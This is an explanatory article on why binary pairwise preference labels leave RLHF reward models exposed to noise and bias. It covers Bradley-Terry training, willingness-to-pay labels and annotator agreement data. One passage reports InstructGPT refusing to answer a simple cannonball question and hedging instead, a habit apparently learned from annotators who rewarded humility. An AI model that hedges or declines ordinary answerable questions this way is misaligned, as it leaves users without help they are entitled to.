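# Why Coarse Pairwise Preference Data Leaves RLHF Reward Models Open to Noise and Bias

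## How a reward model learns from pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people approve of. A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably follow instructions. Because nobody knows how to write a formula that scores an answer for helpfulness or honesty, RLHF uses a second model, called the reward model, which learns to predict human judgments from a sample of answers that people have judged. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how good people would find the answer. RLHF then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

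In most preference data, an annotator (a person or, now often, another AI model) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The dataset records only a binary label for which answer won. Critics often say these labels are too coarse because they omit how much better the chosen answer was, which part of it was better, and why. They argue that this leaves the reward model exposed to mistakes and bias. Whether this criticism is right depends on how the reward model uses the labels.

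### The training pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the recipe its standard form. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these examples. Models then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers. The smallest unit of the resulting data is a prompt, two sampled answers and a choice between them. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the final word-producing layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

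The language model being trained, called the policy, then wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model gave each whole answer one score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF usually treats all the words of an answer as one action with one reward, whereas other reinforcement learning often rewards each step. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty when the policy's word probabilities drifted from those of the model it started from. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

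The method worked, whatever flaws its labels had. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers can also skip parts of the pipeline. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers from it and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Problems with the labels can still affect both methods, because best-of-N relies on a reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by putting the policy's probabilities into the reward model's loss function.

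### Why comparisons and not scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. They asked people to compare behaviors rather than score them, because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Contractors watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed the better behavior, which typically took three to five seconds. About 900 of these comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed.

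Christiano and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feedback without human inconsistency, using a program that knew the true reward to supply either perfect comparisons or perfect scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. The researchers thought this was probably because rewards varied greatly in scale, which made scores hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither kind was consistently better. These results suggest that comparisons are easier to ask for and easier to fit. They do not show that a comparison holds as much information as an accurate score, and Christiano and colleagues note that the relative size of rewards was important to learning on the robotics tasks.

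In one respect, the 2017 interface was less coarse than many later ones, because contractors did not have to prefer one clip to the other. If they called two clips equally good, the training target became an even split, and if they said they couldn't compare them, the pair was dropped from the data. The format changed when the method moved to language. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from a 2019 project in which people chose among four texts to 2020 work on summarization that used pairs. Ouyang and colleagues then went back to larger groups to save time. Their contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent judgments. When the team shuffled all the pairs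 into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team kept all the pairs from each prompt together.

### The Bradley-Terry model and one training step

A reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The model assumes that

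P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues liken the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. (Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards until the contractors' example answers averaged zero.) A reward model trained this way therefore learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good.

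Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, this means reducing the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5, and the annotator chose A. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model gave this choice a probability of 62 percent. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Training widens the gap between A and B in proportion to the steepness of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted probability, or about 0.38.

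If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been about 0.97, and the push would have been about 0.62 in the other direction. If A had already led by 4 points, choosing A would have produced a push of only 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues find the same factor in the gradient of DPO, where it gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The size of the push depends on how improbable the choice was under the model's current rewards, not on how much the choice mattered to the annotator. Suppose an annotator chooses A over an otherwise identical B, either because B misspells a word or because B recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine. If the reward model starts with rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B in both cases, the label and loss are the same, and the push is 0.38 both times. The model can't learn from this label alone that an overdose is worse than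 a typo, though it may learn that from other annotators' labels or from other pairs.

### What one label leaves out

The typo and the overdose show the first way binary labels are coarse, since they don't record how strong a preference is. Often the annotator supplied that information and the developers discarded it. Lambert describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators rated their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favoring one answer to strongly favoring the other, and the developers reduced the ratings to binary labels before training. Rankings lose information in a similar way. A contractor who ranks nine answers has revealed that the first is probably much better than the ninth and perhaps only slightly better than the second, but the InstructGPT loss gives both pairs the same weight.

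Labels also don't identify which part of an answer decided the choice. A 500-word answer may lose because of one false sentence, but the label applies equally to the 490 words that were fine. The reward model can learn to penalize the false sentence only indirectly, from many other pairs in which answers with similar sentences lost.

A label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred an answer. The annotator may have found it more accurate, shorter, or just more polite, and the label is the same in each case. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both can be wrong. Annotators can give more detail than this. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they had annotators rate answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and mark eleven yes-or-no properties, including invented facts and harmful advice. The reward model's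 loss function has no way to use this extra information.

The last gap is the lack of information about how much annotators disagree. Most pairs have only one annotator. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason, and acknowledge that several labels per pair would have helped to show where their contractors disagreed. With a single label, a pair that would divide annotators evenly looks the same as one on which they would all agree. Extra annotators reveal the difference only if the training data keep their disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, observe that reward models learn to predict the majority label, so the resulting score no longer shows whether anyone objected. Ten binary labels reduced to one majority vote are more reliable than a single label but hardly more detailed.

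### Three claims that need separate tests

The complaint about coarse labels mixes three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One claim is that binary labels lose information, which can be true even when every label is correct. An unbiased annotator who always picks the better answer still doesn't record how much better it was. If this needs fixing, the solution is to record more information per judgment.

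A second claim is that random errors damage the reward model. Annotators misread, get tired and click the wrong button. These mistakes produce label noise, meaning labels that differ in no consistent direction from the judgment they should have recorded. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, even when one clip is plainly better, so the predicted probability of a choice can never rise above 95 percent. This noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, so more data, or repeated labels for the same pair, can help even if every label remains binary.

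The third claim is that systematic bias enters through the labels. Because this bias skews many labels in the same direction, training on more of them only reinforces it. For example, when InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the unknown factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Annotators may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model learned that preference. If so, the binary format was not the cause, since an annotator who favors hedging would also favor it on an eight-point scale, and might favor it strongly.

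Ghafouri and colleagues say the standard pipeline assumes that each person has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They doubt the first two assumptions for questions about values, but grant that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet the conditions. Where all three assumptions hold, errors and bias are small problems, but a single binary label still doesn't record how strong the preference is, which part of the answer prompted it, or why.

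### Where pairwise preferences are still in use

Pairwise preferences no longer dominate training as they did in 2022. Where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, developers now use that check as the reward. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this approach requires tasks with a clear right answer. For open-ended tasks, many researchers have turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training with rubrics depends heavily on the quality of that judge, and that even in mathematics one may want to reward style and length as well as correctness.

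Newer kinds of reward have mostly supplemented pairwise preferences rather than replaced them. According to Lambert, the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 finished training with a stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash*, a report from February 2026, also combines checkable rewards with human preference feedback. Its developers first train separate expert models for human preference, mathematics, code and tool use, among others, and then merge the experts' skills into a single model. Rubric systems still use comparisons too. In its reinforcement learning stage, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses only pairwise preferences to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a judge compares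 answers two at a time using rubrics that adapt to the case.

According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense of human annotators by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models, and the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it collected them. Most of the public evidence about how binary labels affect reward models therefore comes from older or smaller datasets than those used for the leading systems.

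## What a single choice does not reveal about preference strength

A binary label can be the same whether the rejected answer contains a misspelled word or recommends a tenfold overdose. Asking a hundred people about each pair would produce much the same vote count for both, since almost everyone would prefer the answer without the error in either case.

### Two meanings of preference strength

"Preference strength" can mean either the agreement share, which is the fraction of people who would choose the first answer over the second, or the size of improvement, which is how much more the better answer is worth. Counting votes measures the agreement share. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses the examples of a typo and dangerous medical advice to show that a vote can be nearly unanimous whether the improvement is tiny or huge.

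An important difference between two answers can also produce a narrow margin. Suppose one answer is long and well written but gives the wrong dose in the middle, and most annotators miss it. The correct answer might then win only 55 percent of its comparisons, even though the correction could save someone's life.

A third mismatch arises when people want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an exact win rate for one pair of answers can leave open which answer is better for people on average. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer answer A by one unit of benefit each, and the other 40 prefer B. If the 40 prefer B by one unit each, A does more good in total, but if they prefer B by ten units each, B does more good even though the vote is still 60 to 40 for A.

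### How the Bradley-Terry model reads size from frequency

The Bradley-Terry model connects the two quantities by assumption. If p is the probability that people choose A over B, its formula can be turned around to give

r(A) − r(B) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

A win rate of 75 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, 90 percent to 2.2, and 99 percent to 4.6. The gap is infinite at 100 percent.

Win rates can indicate preference strength if annotators' errors are about as large for every pair. Suppose an annotator's impression of each answer is its true worth plus a random error, and the annotator picks the answer that makes the better impression. Errors of similar size will often reverse a small difference in worth and seldom a large one, so the win rate tracks the size of the difference. But errors can vary in size between pairs. When two answers are identical except for one misspelled word,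 there is almost nothing to misjudge, so the correctly spelled answer wins every time even though the difference is trivial. When an overdose is buried in a long technical answer, the error in judging that answer can be larger than a difference that matters a great deal, so the win rate can understate that difference.

These mistakes carry through to the policy. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues describe, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward. With the strength of that adjustment set to 1, the spelling error's gap of 4.6 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 99. The buried overdose, where the better answer wins 55 percent of the time, has a gap of 0.2, which multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Training would therefore correct the spelling much more strongly than the dose.

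### One comparison per pair gives no frequency

All this assumes that someone has measured p. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that in many practical situations, a pair has only one annotation, or at most a few. With a single annotation, the observed win rate is either 0 or 100 percent, and the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite in both cases. If a reward model could score each answer independently and without constraint, training would push the two rewards further apart for as long as it continued.

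Collecting a handful of annotations per pair helps only modestly. If 70 percent of people would choose A, ten annotators will usually give it between five and nine votes, and those counts correspond to reward gaps from 0 to 2.2. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to state how likely people are to prefer an answer. It found few datasets with enough annotators per pair, so it used labels produced by another AI model.

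A single choice is an uncertain record of even one person's opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a project on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The test is small, but it suggests that many of these labels would have been different on another day.

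The strength of a preference is hardest to estimate from choices when the preference is strong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse answer about once in 56 comparisons when the reward gap is 4 and about once in 400 when it is 6, so distinguishing these gaps depends on rare votes for the worse answer. Estimating a gap of 6 takes about 43 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap of 2 to the same precision. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a general version of this for reward functions that are linear in an answer's features: when the data contain only choices, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

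Sawarni and colleagues propose using the time an annotator takes, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In their model of decision-making, the reward gap equals the average choice (counted as +1 or −1) divided by the average decision time. As rewards grow, an estimate that uses both loses accuracy much more slowly than one that uses choices alone. It was also more accurate in simulations and on preferences between images. The method may work less well on text. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found response times useless as a sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset of judgments on chatbot answers, perhaps because its annotators also had to write justifications. Speed also reflects how easy a choice was, so an annotator may decide quickly because of a typo that matters little.

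### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum argue that better counting cannot solve the problem because pairwise choices are the wrong kind of data. They call such data ordinal, meaning that it records only which of two answers is better. Cardinal data also records how much better that answer is.

Their argument starts from what a developer eventually has to choose, which is a whole language model and not a single answer. They treat a language model π as a rule that gives, for each prompt x, a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y. They then assume that the developer's preferences among models satisfy four standard conditions of decision theory. The developer can compare any two models, ranks them without circles, has no sudden jumps in preference, and does not reverse a preference between two models when both are mixed in equal measure with a third. A known result from economics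 then guarantees that some reward function r exists such that the developer ranks models by

U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y).

A model's value is the sum of its expected rewards over all prompts. The size of each reward therefore matters, because a loss on one prompt can cancel a gain on another.

The theorem is that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons between answers can select the most preferred available model for every preference that meets the four conditions and every set of models that training could reach. This applies to RLHF, DPO and any future method that uses only such comparisons, however many it receives.

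Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 writes the better poem. A developer who cares mostly about medicine prefers model 1, and one who cares mostly about poetry prefers model 2. But they agree on which medical answer and which poem is better, so they would label every pair identically. An algorithm given identical data must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

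The theorem concerns only the loss of information. No one in the example makes a mistake or has a bias. The algorithm serves one developer at a time, so it does not need to combine the two developers' preferences, but it cannot determine which developer it is serving.

Whitfill and Slocum use three prompts to illustrate that a choice does not reveal the strength of a preference. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a gain worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, a gain worth 0.2 on each prompt. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6. If the medical gain had been worth 0.3, model B would have been better by 0.1, and the three labels would have been the same.

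### Willingness to pay as a label

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They prefer money to an ordinary rating scale because five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. Money is also a scale that annotators already know, and it applies to medical questions as well as poems.

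If w is the stated payment, the reward model learns by reducing

loss = ( r(better) − r(worse) − w )².

This loss gives each pair a finite target gap. It penalizes a predicted gap that is too wide as much as one that is too narrow, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the gap widens in the direction of the label. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained this way leads to the most preferred model from any available set if the payments are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of answers. They also derive a counterpart of DPO called CDPO, which trains the policy directly on the payments.

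They then collected more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, were paid about $15 an hour. Naming a payment reportedly made each item take 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. If that holds more widely, the extra information takes little additional time to collect. In one randomly drawn example, an annotator named a payment of 6.34 for a proper answer about data structures over a reply that was just a spreadsheet error message. In another annotation, the payment was 0.13 for the better of two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

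The data are limited, though, because each training item has only one annotator. The dataset therefore replaces a single binary judgment with a single numerical one. Several annotators judged a small set of items and agreed about 67 percent of the time. Whitfill and Slocum also tried a version in which annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, so some of the labels aren't sums of money. To make annotators comparable, they divided each person's values by that person's standard deviation, which removes any real difference in how much the annotators cared.

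The payments were also hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found hypothetical and real payments to be broadly similar. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides some support for using stated payments. In that study, 530 people from 52 countries conversed with four versions of a chatbot, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The payments put the four versions in the same order as the rankings and ratings did, and were $0.43 a week higher for the favorite than for the unmodified model. Ratings and payments indicated the same favorite in 72.3 percent of individual cases.

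Kirk and colleagues also found that participants' rankings didn't clearly separate a version tuned to the individual user from one tuned on everyone's preferences, but their ratings, which used a finer scale, put the individual version ahead by 1.46 points. Still, these payments were hypothetical too. They put chatbots in a sensible order, but that doesn't show that an answer valued at five dollars is worth five times as much as one valued at a dollar, which Whitfill and Slocum's method requires. The method also needs annotators to notice what is at stake, because someone who overlooks the wrong dose will not pay to have it corrected.

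Whitfill and Slocum offer two statistical checks of their data, but neither is very informative. First, they find that the payments don't follow the logistic distribution and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the logistic curve in that model describes random variation in judging a single pair, so payments across 25,000 different pairs need not follow it even if the model is right. Second, they compare how well two trained models predict payments on unseen pairs. The model trained on payments had a squared error 55.92 percent lower than the one trained on binary labels. A model trained to predict payments should do better at this, if only because it has learned their typical range. The result suggests that the payments contain a learnable pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern reflects what people value.

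### Three experiments

A fairer test is whether the payments lead to models that people prefer. This is hard to measure directly because a person might need weeks to decide between two full chatbots. In their first experiment, Whitfill and Slocum therefore used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose the better answer to each prompt, stated a payment, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the weight on one model relative to the other. In this setting, DPO in effect counts which model won more prompts, while CDPO adds up the payments.

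CDPO favored the model that the annotator preferred in 90.27 percent of 401 cases, and DPO, which simply counts wins, did so in 83.29 percent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO made an acceptable choice 91.67 percent of the time and DPO 33.33 percent (the figures add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct when the annotator is indifferent). This is the best evidence in the paper, since the final verdict is a human judgment about whole models and not another payment. However, the same person gave the payments and the verdict, and may have tried to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promising results, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

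The second experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of answers from a large public dataset. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only its sign. The CDPO model's answers earned about 50 percent more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with a large difference in score. But the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so CDPO was trained on error-free measurements of the quantity used to evaluate it. The experiment therefore shows how much a policy can gain from perfect cardinal labels, which people can't supply.

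In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum repeated the training with the real payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model agreed with the annotator's ranking of a pair of answers, with different weights or on different kinds of pairs. The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. The last row shows how often the trained model beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a public test of chatbot answers.

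| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as CDPO giving up some accuracy on style to get more of the important pairs right, with no improvement in the number of pairs it gets right overall. The pattern fits their theory, but accuracy is poor. Both methods are barely better than chance on the unweighted pairs and worse than chance on differences of substance. The improvement on payment-weighted pairs is partly expected, because CDPO trained on payments. Arena-Hard is a more independent test, but the gain on it is only about two percentage points, reported without standard errors.

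The results also depend heavily on β, a DPO setting that controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. The table uses 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0 percent of the unweighted pairs correctly and DPO 50.0 percent, and at 0.25 both fell to 34.0 percent. CDPO matched or beat DPO at all three values, but the size of its benefit is hard to judge because changing β alone moved CDPO's accuracy by 31 points.

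### When the order of answers is enough

The theorem rules out an ordinal method that always succeeds, but it does not show that ordinal methods usually fail. The failure described in the proof cannot occur if one available model gives the better answer to every prompt, because the labels then identify that model. It also could not occur if training could adjust the answer to each prompt without affecting any other, because training could then select the preferred answer every time without information about how strongly it was preferred.

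Real training is more constrained, because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much it can change. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27 percent of them ended higher than it began, although the average loss fell. So training does sacrifice some pairs for others, but this measurement doesn't show whether it sacrifices the wrong ones.

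*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much a training method can lose when users have different rewards and each chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. It depends on β (unrelated to the DPO setting), which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. For large β, the best possible method has a distortion of about β/2. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β even with no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. With the penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the annotators compare. Binary choices thus permit some guarantee, though a weak one, and the standard methods don't achieve the best guarantee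 available.

In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, each label records without error which answer the developer prefers, so asking again would always produce the same label. That leaves no choice frequencies from which the Bradley-Terry model could estimate preference strength. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that people choose with some randomness, so win rates carry information about preference strength. A defender of ordinary RLHF can therefore accept the theorem and reply that real annotators are noisy. To answer that reply, Whitfill and Slocum have to rely on the typo and the medical error, and on the lack of repeated comparisons.

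### What a reward model recovers from many single choices

A reward model can partly make up for the lack of repeated comparisons by learning from similar pairs together. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand different pairs in which the answers differ mainly by a misspelling, with one label each, and the correctly spelled answer wins 970 times. A network that recognizes misspellings will learn a reward gap of about 3.5, the Bradley-Terry value for the group's 97 percent win rate. Kaufmann and colleagues give this tendency to treat similar answers alike as one reason reward gaps stay finite and meaningful in practice.

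Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons seeks the reward function whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. If a reward function the model can represent matches the true probabilities exactly, training on enough single comparisons will recover those probabilities. Pooling can therefore supply the missing frequencies, at least in principle. It doesn't solve the problem with the typo, because a frequency still doesn't show how strongly people prefer one response to another.

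Binary choices can still sometimes reveal which of two faults matters more. Suppose an annotator sees one answer with the right dose and a misspelled word, and another with perfect spelling and ten times the dose. Choosing the first shows that the dose matters more than the spelling, and a reward model can apply this to other answers. Enough choices of this kind put many different merits and faults on a common scale. This may help explain a result from simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, who knew the true value of every item. Models trained on binary choices alone learned something about how much the items differed in value, even when the simulated choices contained no randomness. Adding simulated response times helped further, and the improved method needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the standard one.

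However, such trade-offs have to occur within a pair, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Annotators therefore never choose between a better medical answer for one user and a better poem for another. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about data in which annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code. Such data give no basis for comparing poems with code. Whitfill and Slocum's proof relies on the absence of such comparisons, and pooling does not supply them.

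There is little evidence here on how much preference strength real reward models recover, and it is discouraging. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, compared the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model with human ratings of 500 pairs of answers. The rank correlation was 0.246, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order. It fell to 0.200 when the researchers left out the 5 percent of pairs on which annotators agreed most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller general-purpose language model, reached 0.431 on the full set. However, this is only one reward model, and open-ended questions are a hard case because they have many good answers.

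Kaufmann and colleagues also used the MultiPref dataset, which has four annotations for every pair, to train reward models to give a wider score gap to pairs with stronger preferences. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of whether a reward model ranks the best answer first. Measuring preference strength by agreement among the four annotators raised the benchmark score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. On this evidence, annotator agreement looks like the more useful measure. But RewardBench 2 checks only whether the best answer comes first, so it doesn't test whether a reward model penalizes an overdose error more than a typo.

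## How often annotators disagree, and why

Agreement rates are the usual evidence of how noisy preference labels are, but they are informative about a pair only if the developer knows why annotators disagreed. A six-to-four vote may come from careless annotators, from people who see no difference and pick at random, or from two groups who want different things.

### Agreement in the early datasets

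The contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on the better answer 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired, whose labels it kept out of training, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, although they hadn't taken the screening test used to select the main group. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, researchers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so even people who knew the task well agreed no more often.

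Anthropic found less agreement in collecting the dataset now known as HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. Anthropic let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and vetted them mainly on how well they wrote. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. They suspected that this sample was unusually hard, since the reward model also did several points worse on it. The researchers also expected crowdworkers to do little fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

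Agreement can be somewhat higher. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 sampled pairs. The paper gives a range of 60 to 75 percent for comparison. AI annotators agreed more than 90 percent of the time, though models that share a bias would also agree.

### What a raw agreement rate means

Two annotators who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time, so 63 percent is much closer to chance than to full agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

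κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a raw agreement rate of 63 percent gives a kappa of 0.26, 72.6 percent gives 0.45, and 80 percent gives 0.60. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's data, shows why agreement has to be measured item by item. Its annotators labeled 400 items a second time as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. The two rounds produced almost the same totals, with 184 and 183 items labeled unhelpful, but kappa was only 0.50 because items often received a different label the second time.

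Estimating an error rate from an agreement rate requires an assumption about why annotators disagree. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability a. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is a² + (1 − a)². Under these assumptions, InstructGPT's 72.6 percent agreement rate implies that a is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong.

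Suppose instead that 45 percent of the pairs are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and the other 55 percent are so close that people choose at random. Annotators would again agree about 72.5 percent of the time, although none of the labels would be a mistake. The rate would be the same if, on those 55 percent, half the annotators firmly preferred one response and half firmly preferred the other, and every label would then correctly record what one person wants.

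The limit on a reward model's accuracy depends on what causes the disagreement. A perfect model would predict about 84 percent of individual labels if errors cause all of it, but only about 73 percent if close or divisive pairs do. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4 percent of the labels of annotators whose data they had trained on. This matches the lower limit, but an imperfect model could easily get the same score if errors caused the disagreement.

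### How filtering raises agreement

Nvidia reports much higher agreement for its HelpSteer datasets. It uses a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those above.

In *HelpSteer2*, the second dataset in the series, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer on a five-point scale. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings closest to each other, and to 0.791 after they also dropped answers whose remaining ratings were still far apart. The team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

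Annotators also compared the same answers directly, on a scale from one being much better to the other being much better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for these raw judgments. Keeping the three most similar judgments for each pair, and dropping the 10 percent of pairs where even these were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. A similar procedure gave 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 annotators.

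Choosing the three most similar judgments out of five would raise agreement even if the judgments were random. The filtered figures describe only the labels that were kept, so the raw 0.489 is a better guide to how much annotators agree. Filtering removes careless work, but HelpSteer2 acknowledges that annotators may also differ because of personal preference, and filtering removes those differences too.

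### Why annotators prefer opposite answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the disagreements that such filtering usually hides, using the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref has four judgments for each of about 10,000 pairs. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two come from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has three to five judgments for each of about 12,000 pairs, including those that Nvidia had filtered out. Its annotators rated each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the differences between ratings.

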